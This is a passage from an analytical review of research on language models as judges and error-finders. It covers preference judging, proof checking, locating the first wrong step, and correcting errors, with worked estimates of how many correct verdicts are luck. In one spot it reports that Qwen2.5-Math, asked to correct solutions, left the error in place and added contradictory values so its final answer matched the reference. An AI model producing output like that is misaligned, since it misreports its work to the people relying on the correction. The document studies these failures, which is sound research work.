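The same researchers found hardly any such mismatches on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Invalid reasoning rarely leads to the right answer there because each problem has many possible wrong answers. A comparison between two answers has only two possible outcomes, so a model that guesses will pick the right one half the time.

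### How many right verdicts luck would produce

Suppose a judge identifies the real reason in 60 percent of pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. It is right in all of the first group and half of the second, or 80 percent overall. A quarter of its correct verdicts (20 out of 80) come from coin tosses. Comparing its verdicts with its reasons would show a large gap, even though the judge has no hidden knowledge.

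The same reasoning can be used to estimate the share of lucky verdicts from a judge's accuracy. If all its mistakes come from coin tosses, lucky guesses are as common as mistakes, so they make up (1 − a)/a of its correct verdicts, where a is its accuracy. Zongqi Wang and colleagues report accuracy on HelpSteer3 for all three models, which allows a rough comparison, but the calculations in the last two columns are not theirs.

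| Model | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique | Share that coin tosses would produce | Accuracy where the critique is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 21.8% | about 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 24.3% | about 58% |
| RM-R1 (7B) | 65.0% | 44.2% | 53.9% | about 45% |

The last column is the more direct test. If models often detected the real flaw but failed to write it down, their verdicts should stay accurate when their critiques fail. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct verdicts with flawed critiques make up 21.4 percent of all pairs (26.1 percent of the 82.1 percent with correct verdicts), and wrong verdicts make up 17.9 percent. If every wrong verdict also came with a flawed critique, then 39.3 percent of pairs had flawed critiques, and Gemini's verdict was correct in 54 percent of those, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

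The assumption about wrong verdicts roughly matches the researchers' finding that a wrong preference almost always came with a flawed critique. It does lower the figures in the last column somewhat, because a model counts as failing if it spots a real flaw but gives it too little weight, or if a misleading feature leads it to the wrong answer. This may be why RM-R1 falls below 50 percent.

Something beyond chance may explain a little more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 58 percent, but it needn't be knowledge of the flaw. For example, people may tend to prefer longer or better-organized answers, and a judge that favors the same answers will do better than chance without noticing what is wrong with the others. These figures give little reason to think that the models often recognized the decisive flaw but didn't mention it.

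Proof checking needs a slightly different calculation, because a checker may lean towards accepting or rejecting. Its false-alarm rate, the share of valid proofs that it rejects, gives a rough idea of how often it would reject a flawed proof without seeing the actual flaw. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejects 21.1 percent of valid proofs. Let u be the share of flawed proofs whose real flaw it misses, and suppose it rejects 21.1 percent of those as well:

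- Its total rejections are (1 − u) + 0.211u, which has to equal 0.733.
- That gives u = 0.338, so it misses the real flaw in about 34 percent of the flawed proofs.
- It rejects 21.1 percent of those anyway, which is about 7 percent of all flawed proofs.

By this estimate, about a tenth of its correct rejections are lucky. The table repeats the calculation for four other models and also shows the maximum share of flawed proofs each could have rejected for a poor reason, given its scores. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are rough estimates based on the rates Kong and colleagues published.

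| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected | Lucky rejections | Rejections for a poor reason, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 21.1 | 73.3 | 7.1 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 70.6 | 8.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1 | 65.0 | 17.3 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 49.0 | 3.3 | 19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 37.9 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

GPT-5.2 rejects a third of valid proofs, so more than a quarter of its correct rejections could be luck. Excluding rejections that could be luck for both models, GPT-5.2 is only slightly better at finding flaws than Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 48 percent against 46. Judged by verdicts alone, the gap is much larger, at 65.0 percent against 49.0.

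Of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 95 false alarms, 94 were cases of excessive strictness, such as rejecting a proof because it skipped a routine step. Models were instructed to "judge conservatively" whenever a step lacked full justification, which probably encouraged this. When a model makes the same complaint about a flawed proof, it reaches the right verdict by luck, because the complaint has nothing to do with the real flaw.

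The estimate is sensitive to the assumption that GPT-5.5-xhigh objects to 21.1 percent of the flawed proofs whose real flaw it misses. The true rate could be higher if flawed proofs are untidier than valid ones and give a strict reader more to object to. At 40 percent, the model's lucky rejections would rise from 7 percent of the flawed proofs to about 18 percent.

With the lower figure, lucky rejections account for only about 3.6 points of the 18.2-point drop from 73.3 to 55.1, because each still earns half a mark. The rest must come from incomplete critiques, added false complaints, reasons that differ from the reviewer's, or flaws that the model detected but didn't name. The published scores don't separate these causes, so VerifierBench allows for more unspoken knowledge than the preference data do, but gives no direct evidence of it.

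### When a reason is different but not wrong

All three studies judge models' reasons by comparing them with human ones. A good argument for this is that models are much worse at judging critiques without a human reference. Zongqi Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then tried to reproduce the labels automatically. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 36 of the 49 labels when it judged the critiques directly, and with 45 when it compared the main points of each critique with those of the human one. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, agreement rose from 24 to 42.

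The drawback is that a model can give a good reason that the human experts left out. In one HelpSteer3 pair, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher, and one answer suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe. One of GPT-5's objections was that this answer overlooks Douglas Hurd, who was also one of Thatcher's ministers. The objection is sensible, and one human evaluator had mentioned the name Douglas too, but the step that turned the evaluators' comments into a list dropped it as extraneous. This didn't lower GPT-5's score, because its other reasons covered all three points on the list, but a judge that had made only the point about Hurd would have scored zero.

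The advertising pair has similar problems. The only point o3 missed was that hashtags don't belong in ads, which is a matter of taste. The user's "count limit 100" could also mean either characters or words. The experts took it to mean characters, but answer A is well under 100 words, so a judge that took it to mean words would have had no reason to complain about the length.

Rationale consistency gives no credit or penalty for reasons that don't match the experts' list, so it treats a true point that the experts omitted exactly like an invented one. Binghai Wang and colleagues show that the measure is stable. Two different models produced nearly identical scores when they did the matching, and the tested models ranked similarly on a separate set of creative-writing examples with different annotators. This stability doesn't show whether the unmatched reasons were bad. It would help to know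 how much of one expert's list another expert would recover, because a top score of 0.4 would be close to human performance if people reached 0.5, but far below it if they reached 0.9.

The similarity score used by Zongqi Wang and colleagues penalizes extra arguments. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of human points that the model recovers with the share of the model's points that match a human one. When the human critique names a fatal error, only that error counts on the human side. If a model names the same error and adds two more arguments that the scorer labels decisive, it recovers every human point but only a third of its own points match, so its F1 score is 0.5. In training, a critique has to score above 0.5 to count as sound, so this one would fail even though it found the fatal error. If the researchers used the same cut-off to arrive at the 26.10 percent, some of the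 "flawed" critiques behind that figure may have identified the right problem.

The label "flawed" also covers both false critiques and true ones that dwell on trivial points. Both are a problem for a reader who relies on the critique to find the main flaw, but only the false ones misinform. The French Revolution example falls somewhere between a wrong reason and a different one. The model was wrong to call both answers accurate, but its praise for the first answer's several interconnected causes is close to the human complaint that the second puts too much weight on one weak king.

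Proofs leave less room for differences of taste, but what counts as an error still depends on the reviewer's notes. Kong and colleagues instruct the meta-verifier not to grade the proof again, so if a model finds a real error that the reviewer missed, the meta-verifier treats it as a false complaint. After the first fatal error, where the reviewers didn't have to record anything further, a model can raise additional problems without losing credit as long as the text of the proof supports them.

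Two other features of the proof labels affect the scores. A proof counts as invalid if the reviewer recorded any error in it, even if the argument still holds. In 11 of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, the defect it missed was a citation error, such as attributing a result to the wrong earlier step. Many mathematicians would accept such a proof with a correction. The reviewers could also see models' assessments of each proof. They were told to rely on their own judgement, but if those assessments still drew their attention to the kinds of error that models notice, models and reviewers agree more often than they otherwise would have.

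Matching can also give a model too much credit. A critique that lists five reasons may include the experts' main one even if the verdict depended on something else, such as length or layout. None of the three comparisons tests whether the stated reason produced the verdict.

The preference figures also contain some measurement error. Gemini's scores differed from the hand labels in 3 to 10 of 49 cases, depending on how similarity was calculated. This error rate of 6 to 20 percent applies to the same scoring method that marked the critiques as flawed in 26.10 percent of Gemini's correct verdicts. Gemini graded its own critiques for that figure, while the critiques from Claude and RM-R1 had an outside grader.

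## Can a model that knows an answer is wrong find the step where it fails?

A model that knows an answer is wrong often can't find the step where it fails. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models check solutions to hard physics problems. On average, the models noticed 62 percent of the flawed solutions but identified the faulty step in only 26 percent. Telling the models the correct final answer raised both figures, mostly because they then flagged more solutions.

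Error localization means naming the step or passage where an error occurs. It is more specific than a verdict but doesn't explain the flaw. It is easier to score than an explanation because researchers can compare step numbers, whereas scoring on VerifierBench requires matching both the step and the reason.

How well a model judges whether a solution is correct is a poor guide to how well it can find the step where the solution fails. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested five models on solutions whose errors experts had marked. One of its datasets has 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a deliberately misleading solution. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged solutions in this set about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fell well behind them when it had to identify the first error.

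### Finding a mistake that is certainly there

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* tests models on solutions that all contain a mistake and prompts them for the number of the first wrong step, so they don't have to decide whether a solution is correct. It uses 1,002 solutions to grade-school word problems, averaging 5.9 steps, and 2,077 solutions to competition problems, averaging 13.3 steps. Choosing a step at random would be right 18.3 percent of the time on the grade-school set and 9.5 percent on the competition set.

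Six models from 2024 attempted the task with three different inputs: the problem and the wrong solution alone, those two plus a correct reference solution, and those two plus a corrected version of the wrong solution. The table shows the percentage of first errors each model located.

| Model | Grade school: no help | Reference | Corrected version | Competition: no help | Reference | Corrected version |
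|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

For the five models other than Qwen2.5-Math, having a full correct solution as a reference raised the average from 50 to 60 percent on the grade-school problems and from 30 to 38 percent on the competition problems. Even with the reference, these models missed the first error in most of the competition solutions.

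The faulty step can be hard to find, in part because a reference solution often takes a different route from the student's. In one problem about kitchens on a space station, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference takes three steps and uses no unknown. The two solutions share no intermediate quantities until the student's fourth step, so a line-by-line comparison doesn't reveal the mistake.

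The researchers gave the model the reference solution and the student's solution and asked it to correct the student's work with as few changes as possible. The corrected version keeps the student's method, so the error should be where it first differs from the student's solution. Up to the error, the corrected versions were closer in meaning to the students' work than the references were. This closeness was the best predictor of whether a model would find the error, while the model's ability to solve the problem predicted very little.

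The corrected version makes the task easier partly because the model must already have some idea of where the solution goes wrong to change only what is wrong. This makes it more surprising that the five models still missed about 56 percent of the errors in the competition solutions. But they had to answer with only a number, and would probably have done better if they could have written out the comparison.

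Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba trained to solve mathematics problems, solved 87 percent of the competition problems, more than any other model. Yet it did worse on the grade-school set when it was given help. When it wrote corrected versions of students' solutions, it often left the mistake in place and added contradictory values later so that the final answer matched the reference. In one example, it could correctly do the step that the student got wrong only when it solved the problem from scratch.

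The kind of mistake also affected which step models picked. When students had misunderstood the question, which accounts for 29 percent of the grade-school set, models tended to pick a step well after the misunderstanding. Models showed no such tendency with calculation slips.

### What the right answer adds

Yeadon and colleagues used harder physics solutions, and the errors in them arose naturally. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions for testing AI. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had errors and reached a wrong answer, and 24 had errors but reached the right answer. The eight checkers ranged from fairly weak models, such as Qwen3-32B, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

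Each checker read every solution without the correct answer, and again with it. The prompt that supplied the answer also warned that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step. The 107 flawed solutions turned out as follows, pooled over all the checkers:

| Outcome | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The checker missed the error | 38.3% | 16.5% |
| It flagged a step before the first error | 14.7% | 11.0% |
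| It flagged the right step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| It flagged a step after the first error | 20.9% | 34.7% |

With the answer, checkers missed far fewer flawed solutions, but flags after the first error rose by more than correct flags did.

A checker that flags more solutions will also hit the right step more often by accident. To allow for this, Yeadon and colleagues worked out how often each checker would have been right if it had flagged the same solutions but chosen the step at random. They then calculated a skill score:

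skill = (L − C) / (1 − C)

L is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker named the right step, and C is the share expected from random choices. A score of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect. The average score rose from 0.199 without the answer to 0.306 with it. These scores imply that C rose from about 8 percent to about 10.5 percent, so luck accounts for roughly 3 points of the 12-point gain in L, leaving about 9 points.

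By a rough calculation, about three quarters of that 9-point rise in the skill score came from flagging more solutions rather than from locating errors more accurately. The share of the checkers' flags on flawed solutions that identified the right step rose only from 42 percent without the answer (26.1 out of 61.7) to 45 percent with it (37.9 out of 83.5). If that share had stayed at 42 percent while the number of flags rose as it did, the skill score would still have reached about 0.28. The newly flagged solutions were probably harder, however, so a steady share may hide some improvement.

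Almost all the extra flags were on solutions with wrong answers, where a checker can detect an error by comparing two final answers. The share of these solutions that the checkers flagged rose by 30 percentage points. The share fell by 8 points among the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, but that sample is too small to establish a real decline.

Suppose a program flags every solution whose final answer is wrong and reads none of the steps. It can't locate any errors, but it catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and passes all 130 sound ones, for an average of 88.8 percent across the two groups. The eight models averaged 79.6 percent on the same measure when given the answer.

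People also seem to have more trouble finding flaws in an explanation when its conclusion is correct. Recchia and colleagues had programmers criticize explanations of whether a piece of code worked. The programmers' criticisms matched the reference criticism 60 percent of the time when the explanation reached the wrong conclusion, but only 26 percent of the time when it reached the right conclusion for bad reasons, although there may be more than one way to describe some of those flaws.

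Yeadon and colleagues suggest that checkers given the answer may work backwards from the conclusion, which would explain the late flags, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The late flags could also result from their scoring rule, which counts the earliest false statement as the error even if a later, unrelated mistake makes the answer wrong. In their example, step 2 uses a height of 2R instead of the R given in the problem, and step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final number. A checker that flags step 7 has found a real error, and arguably the more important one, but its flag counts as late.

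People also struggled to agree on which step was wrong. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators chose exactly the same step only 43 percent of the time. For the main study, physicists labelled most of the solutions and two language models debated all of them. When the physicists' review and the models' debate both named a step, they agreed 51 percent of the time, and the lead author settled the disagreements. On the 19 solutions where both reviews matched the final label, the checkers found the right step 38 percent of the time without the answer and 63 percent with it. These were probably the clearest errors, so the higher scores wouldn't carry over to the other solutions, but they suggest that some of the failures there come from uncertain labels.

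The timing of the answer also made a small difference. Checkers located 37.9 percent of the errors when they had the answer from the start, and 41.8 percent when they first committed to a judgement without it and could revise after seeing it.

### Where an error enters and where it shows

A late flag can also mark a step that contains no new mistake. In an invented example, Anna has one more than twice as many books as Ben, and together they have 31. How many does Ben have?

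1. Let b be the number of books Ben has.
2. Anna has 2(b + 1) books, which is 2b + 2.
3. Together they have 3b + 2 books, so 3b + 2 = 31.
4. So 3b = 29, and b is 9⅔.

Step 4 gives a fractional number of books, which is impossible, but the error is in step 2, which should say 2b + 1. The addition in step 3 and the algebra in step 4 are correct. A checker that blames step 4 is justified in judging the solution wrong, but it misplaces the error. Anyone who follows its advice will recheck the division and find nothing to fix.

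*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Yiguo Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PRO for such cases. Many checkers go through a solution in order and stop at the first step that doesn't follow from what came before. PRO adds a check in the other direction, of whether each step can support the next one. Where the two checks disagree, PRO breaks that stretch of reasoning into smaller pieces and checks again.

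The extra check looks only one step ahead, so it wouldn't catch the error in the book problem, where step 3 follows properly from step 2. PRO therefore has a final stage. Once it has found a step where something is visibly wrong, it lists up to five steps, from anywhere in the solution, where the error may have started. It rewrites each one, tests whether the new version fits the surrounding steps, and uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

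Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a medical question about a ten-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. Step 2 of the reasoning makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 make reasonable points about genetic risk and the immune system. Step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is wrong because furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. GoV, a method that checks the reasoning in order, identified step 5 as the failure, while PRO identified step 2, where the error had been inserted. Step 5 also looks like a separate error, so GoV's answer may still help someone repair the text.

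On 400 solutions to grade-school problems, PRO located more first errors than GoV with three of the four underlying models and tied with the fourth, but two of the gains were no more than two points. The difference was larger on 450 medical traces, half of which had inserted errors. PRO located 37 percent of those errors on average, compared with 26 percent for GoV. But PRO accepted 70 percent of the sound traces, while GoV accepted 77 percent.

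The best evidence that errors are harder to trace when they carry through more steps comes from an arithmetic task whose length the researchers could vary. GoV and PRO both scored above 98 percent on the shortest problems, but on the longest, GoV fell to 47 percent and PRO to 57 percent. The gap between them widened with length, as expected, but the researchers tested only one model on this task.

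Tests on the grade-school problems also suggest that spotting trouble and tracing its source are separate tasks. With one model, a stripped-down version of PRO located 56 percent of the errors. Adding the look-ahead check and the finer breakdown helped it notice more trouble but reduced this to 45 percent. Adding the final stage, which traces the trouble back to its source, raised it to 68 percent.

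Later steps can still help a checker. Yeadon and colleagues also showed the checker solutions one step at a time with the rest hidden, and the rate at which it located the error exactly fell from 26.1 to 19.6 percent. Part of that drop may instead come from false alarms, because a checker that must judge every step separately has more chances to raise one before it reaches the error.

### Splitting the reasoning into parts

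Errors in a long argument might be easier to locate if the argument is split into shorter, clearer parts. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, using eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The models wrote their reasoning in steps, each of which had to do exactly one thing. When a model's final answer was wrong, it looked for its first faulty step. For comparison, the researchers joined the same steps into continuous text and asked the model to quote the faulty passage.

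A prefix is called clean when everything before the chosen point is free of errors. Depending on the model, the prefix was clean in 36 to 90 percent of cases when the reasoning was presented as separate steps, and in 17 to 67 percent when it was presented as continuous text. The reasoning was the same in both conditions, so better reasoning can't explain the difference. Part of the difference may come from the form of the reply, since giving a step number is easier than quoting a passage accurately.

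A clean prefix doesn't guarantee a correct location, since a model that always blamed step 1 would get a clean prefix every time. The larger models didn't do this, and their choices clustered around the reference location. Three Claude models, rather than people, produced that reference, and all three agreed in 68 percent of cases. The reference is good enough for comparing the two formats, but the percentages are less certain.

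When a model discarded everything from the chosen step onwards and tried again, it was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer if the steps it kept were free of errors than if they still contained one. Easy problems may account for some of this difference, because their errors are simpler both to find and to fix.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a mathematical proof as a set of small modules, each containing its assumptions, its conclusion and the reasoning that connects them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that any other modules it depends on are correct. Finally, the model reviews all the complaints from these checks and decides which ones count.

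In one proof of an Olympiad problem, an early result shows that a set S cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. A checker reading the original proof has to remember exactly what the early result established. The checker caught the error in the rewritten version, where the result appears next to the argument that misuses it.

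Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with asking the same model to check the original text:

- On 200 competition proofs from *Hard2Verify*, both approaches found around 90 percent of the wrong steps after eight attempts, but the modular method flagged 28 percent fewer sound steps by mistake.
- On 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later disclosed, the modular method found more errors and raised fewer unmatched complaints. Even after eight attempts, though, roughly 40 percent of the known errors escaped both methods.
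- On 16 attempted proofs of research problems, with 24 errors identified by expert referees, the modular method found 66 percent of the errors in a single attempt, compared with 54 percent for the ordinary check. About three quarters of the complaints were correct in both cases.

The last test is the most demanding because a complaint had to give the right reason as well as the right place. It also covers only 24 errors, so the difference between 54 and 66 percent is about three errors.

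Rewriting a proof as modules seems to help for more than one reason. Some of the benefit comes from stating the assumptions clearly, since the rewritten competition proofs were easier to check even when the model read each one all at once. Judging each original step separately did less well than the full method, so splitting a proof into pieces isn't enough if the checker can't see what each piece is allowed to assume.

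### The right sentence and the wrong verdict

So far, locating an error has looked harder than judging whether there is one. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* finds the opposite, using pairs of clinical notes that differ by a single sentence. The model sees only one note from a pair at a time.

Random guessing would judge both notes in a pair correctly 25 percent of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that, and the best reached only 28 percent. Yet on one English test set, the evidence the models quoted from the flawed notes matched the erroneous sentence 87 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for a random choice. The match rate was 70 percent on a Chinese set and 42 percent on a Japanese one, both well above chance.

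These were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which took only one of the four tests, did much better, but it still judged both notes correctly in only 42 percent of pairs.

Quoting the right sentence doesn't prove that a model understood what was wrong with it. On the main English test set, models sometimes reported an error in both the flawed note and the correct one. In 38 percent of those pairs, they quoted the erroneous sentence from the flawed note and the matching sentence from the correct one. Suppose a patient has an infection and the two notes name different bacteria. A model might quote the sentence naming the bacterium each time because a diagnosis is an obvious place for a mistake. The researchers accept that prominence may explain some of the matches.

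Locating an error and giving a verdict also require different judgements. To locate an error, a model only has to pick the most suspicious-looking sentence, but to give a verdict, it has to decide whether that sentence is suspicious enough to count as wrong. A model can rank the sentences well and still judge so strictly that it finds an error in every note. This weakness never shows up in the mathematics tests above where every item contains a mistake, because they don't penalise a model for always finding fault.

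A model can therefore be good at finding the likeliest place for an error and bad at telling whether there is one, so judging an answer, locating its error and explaining that error are not skills that each depend on the one before. A correct explanation of a fatal error still identifies where it is and implies that the answer is flawed. A correct location is good evidence of understanding only if the model stops objecting once the error is fixed, and most of the models that read the clinical notes could not reliably do that.

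## Are models better at correcting an error than at finding it?

Models often correct errors that they can't find, mainly because they can solve the problem again and get it right the second time. The claim that finding is the weaker skill comes from Tyen and colleagues, who showed that PaLM 2 fixed more wrong answers when it restarted from its actual mistake than when it restarted from a random step. On four of their five tasks, though, restarting from a random step gave roughly half the benefit or more. Later experiments suggest that telling a model its answer is wrong helps a lot, telling it where the error is helps a little, and telling it what kind of error it made helps more.

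### Finding mistakes in simple puzzles

Tyen and colleagues used puzzles in which mistakes are clear-cut. PaLM 2 had to sort words, keep track of objects as people swapped them, work out an order from clues, do arithmetic with several operations, or close a sequence of brackets.

For the first four tasks, at least three people without special expertise read each reasoning trace and marked the first wrong step. Their agreement was almost perfect, between 0.979 and 0.998 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A program labelled most of the bracket traces.

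Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. The researchers tried three ways of asking:

- The model reads the whole trace and gives a step number.
- The model reads the trace up to a given step and answers yes or no to whether that step is correct. The first "no" marks the mistake.
- The model does the same, but reasons in writing before each yes or no.

GPT-4 did best, with overall accuracies of 39.8, 52.87 and 43.4 percent for the three methods. Its accuracy varied widely between tasks. With written reasoning, it was right on 91 percent of the swapped-object traces but only 10 percent of the ordering traces. PaLM 2, which had written the traces, never got above 25 percent overall.

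### Going back to the mistake

To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 try again from the point where its reasoning first went wrong, a procedure they called backtracking.

1. PaLM 2 solves the problem at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and at 0 the model always takes the likeliest continuation.
2. The human or automatic labels supply the position of the first mistake. If there is no mistake, the trace stays as it is.
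3. The researchers cut the trace just before the mistake, and PaLM 2 writes that step again at temperature 1, which allows more variety.
4. The new step often repeats the old one word for word, so PaLM 2 tries up to eight times to produce a different one.
5. PaLM 2 completes the solution from the new step at temperature 0.

PaLM 2 is given only the problem and the steps before the cut, with no comment on its error or any sign that it made one. The label affects the result by determining where the cut falls and through the rule that the new step should differ from the old one.

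The table shows the results alongside how often PaLM 2 found the mistake in traces that contained one, both in percent. For each task, the finding column uses the best-performing of the three prompts.

| Task | Mistakes found unaided | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
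| Word sorting | 11.3 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Swapped objects | 56.9 | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Order from clues | 36.7 | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 22.3 | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 17.8 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Word sorting was the only task in which PaLM 2 clearly fixed wrong answers more often than it found mistakes. The two rates were almost equal in two other tasks, and the finding rate was higher in the remaining two. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results also inflates the finding scores. When PaLM 2 had to read the whole trace and give the number of the mistaken step, it found fewer than 6 percent of the mistakes in any task. The two rates also measure different things, because a fix counts only if everything after the new step is right too. The experiment is better evidence that knowing the correct location of a mistake helps PaLM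 2 fix it than that PaLM 2 was good at correcting.

### When correction does more harm than good

Backtracking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. A trace may contain a mistake and still end correctly, like the sorting trace that dropped "hypochlorite" and then recovered it. Going back to the mistake discards the later steps that happened to correct it.

Whether backtracking helps overall therefore depends on how often the model was right to begin with. For the swapped objects, if a is the starting accuracy, the accuracy afterwards is:

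a × (1 − 0.0667) + (1 − a) × 0.4392

Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model that starts at 50 percent accuracy would rise to 68.6 percent, because it has many wrong answers to fix. A model that starts at 99 percent would fall to 92.8 percent, because it has few wrong answers to fix and would lose 6.67 percent of its right ones.

The break-even point is where the losses equal the gains, so a × 0.0667 = (1 − a) × 0.4392. That gives a = 0.4392 / (0.4392 + 0.0667), or about 87 percent. With random locations, the same calculation gives about 75 percent.

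These thresholds are rough because the sample had only 45 right answers for this task, and a loss of 6.67 percent is three answers. The break-even point with true locations would be 95 percent if PaLM 2 had lost one answer and 77 percent if it had lost six.

A model that has to judge, locate and correct its own errors faces the same trade-off. When the models tested by Samanta and colleagues corrected themselves without outside help, they fixed 10.8 percent of their wrong answers but changed 3.9 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. If those rates held at every level of accuracy, self-correction would lower the accuracy of any model that initially got more than about 73 percent of its answers right. The models also became worse at recognizing right answers the longer the process ran, so right answers still under review were at growing risk of being changed to wrong ones.

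Tyen and colleagues also tested how accurate the error locations need to be. They simulated an imperfect error-finder by using the true location some of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, once the finder was right about 60 to 70 percent of the time, the share of wrong answers that correction fixed was larger than the share of right answers it spoiled. This comparison assumes that half of the original answers were right, so a model that is usually right would need a more accurate finder to benefit.

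Even GPT-4's 52.87 percent falls short of that range. The researchers also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes, training it on four of the tasks and testing it on the fifth. It beat the larger version without this training on four of the five tasks, but scored at most 38 percent.

### How much of the gain is a second try?

Samanta and colleagues object that the success of backtracking is "perhaps unsurprising", because continuing from a correct set of steps takes only the abilities that produced the first attempt. On this view, PaLM 2 tried the problem again with its bad steps removed, rather than correcting them.

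Retrying from a random step partly tests how much of the gain comes from a second try alone. On the swapped-objects task, PaLM 2 fixed 20.4 percent of its wrong answers when it retried from a random step and 43.9 percent when it retried from the true error location, so retrying from a random step accounts for 46 percent of the gain. The share is 50 percent for word sorting and 59 percent for both arithmetic and working out an order. It is only 29 percent for the brackets task, where traces average 24.5 steps and a random step is therefore unlikely to be the right one.

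Restarting from a random step differs somewhat from a plain second try. A cut anywhere before the mistake removes it, so some random restarts also began from sound reasoning. But when the random step was correct, PaLM 2 still had to replace it with a different one, which could be a harmless rewording or a new error. A useful comparison would be to let the model solve each problem again from the beginning.

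Samanta and colleagues provide better evidence that the location itself matters. An oracle told their models which answers were wrong, but the models had to find the faulty step before trying again, which produced gains of 15 to 31 percent. The models corrected 34 percent more wrong solutions when they located errors in numbered steps than when they quoted the error from continuous text. Extra attempts can't easily explain that difference, since both versions used the same loop of locating, cutting and retrying.

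The gains of 15 to 31 percent include repeated attempts. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. It used the wrong kind of projection in step 3 but identified step 4 as the error. This left the faulty step in place, so its second answer was also wrong. The model identified step 3 as the error only after the oracle had rejected both answers. It then chose a different method and reached the correct distance, 7.

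### What a hint gives away

Showing a model which step is faulty also reveals that there is an error. To measure how much the location itself adds, an experiment has to compare giving the location with saying only that the answer is wrong.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often a model corrects its errors with and without information about where they are. Over several attempts, a model told only that its answer was wrong corrected 16.9 percent of its errors. The rate rose to 19.1 percent when suspect steps were marked, 19.9 percent when the paper's detector, TokenHD, marked the words or parts of words that were probably wrong, and 20.3 percent when the true locations were marked. More than four fifths of the corrections were therefore possible without knowing where the error was. TokenHD's marks did make correction faster, with 11.4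 percent of the errors fixed after one attempt, compared with 8.9 percent when only the step was marked.

In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared how well vision-language models locate an error with how well they identify its type. The test used questions about pictures and diagrams. GPT-5 inserted one error into the reasoning for each question, and experts checked the results. Each error was a misreading of the image, a misunderstanding of the question, incorrect knowledge or faulty reasoning.

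The models answered 200 of these questions with different amounts of help. The first two columns of figures show the percentages they got right. The last two show how many points they gained when the prompt also marked the faulty step or named the type of error, compared with when it showed the flawed reasoning alone.

| Model | Question only | With the flawed reasoning | Gain from marking the step | Gain from naming the type |
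|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 82.5 | +1.5 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 80.5 | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 80.5 | 81.5 | +1.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 78.5 | 80.0 | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.0 | 74.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro answered three more questions correctly when the wrong step was marked, and sixteen more when the type of error was named. All five models gained from having the step marked, but for any one model the gain is small enough to be chance. Naming the type may help more because it implies what to do next. A model told that it misread the image can look at the image again, whereas a model given only a step number still has to work out what went wrong.

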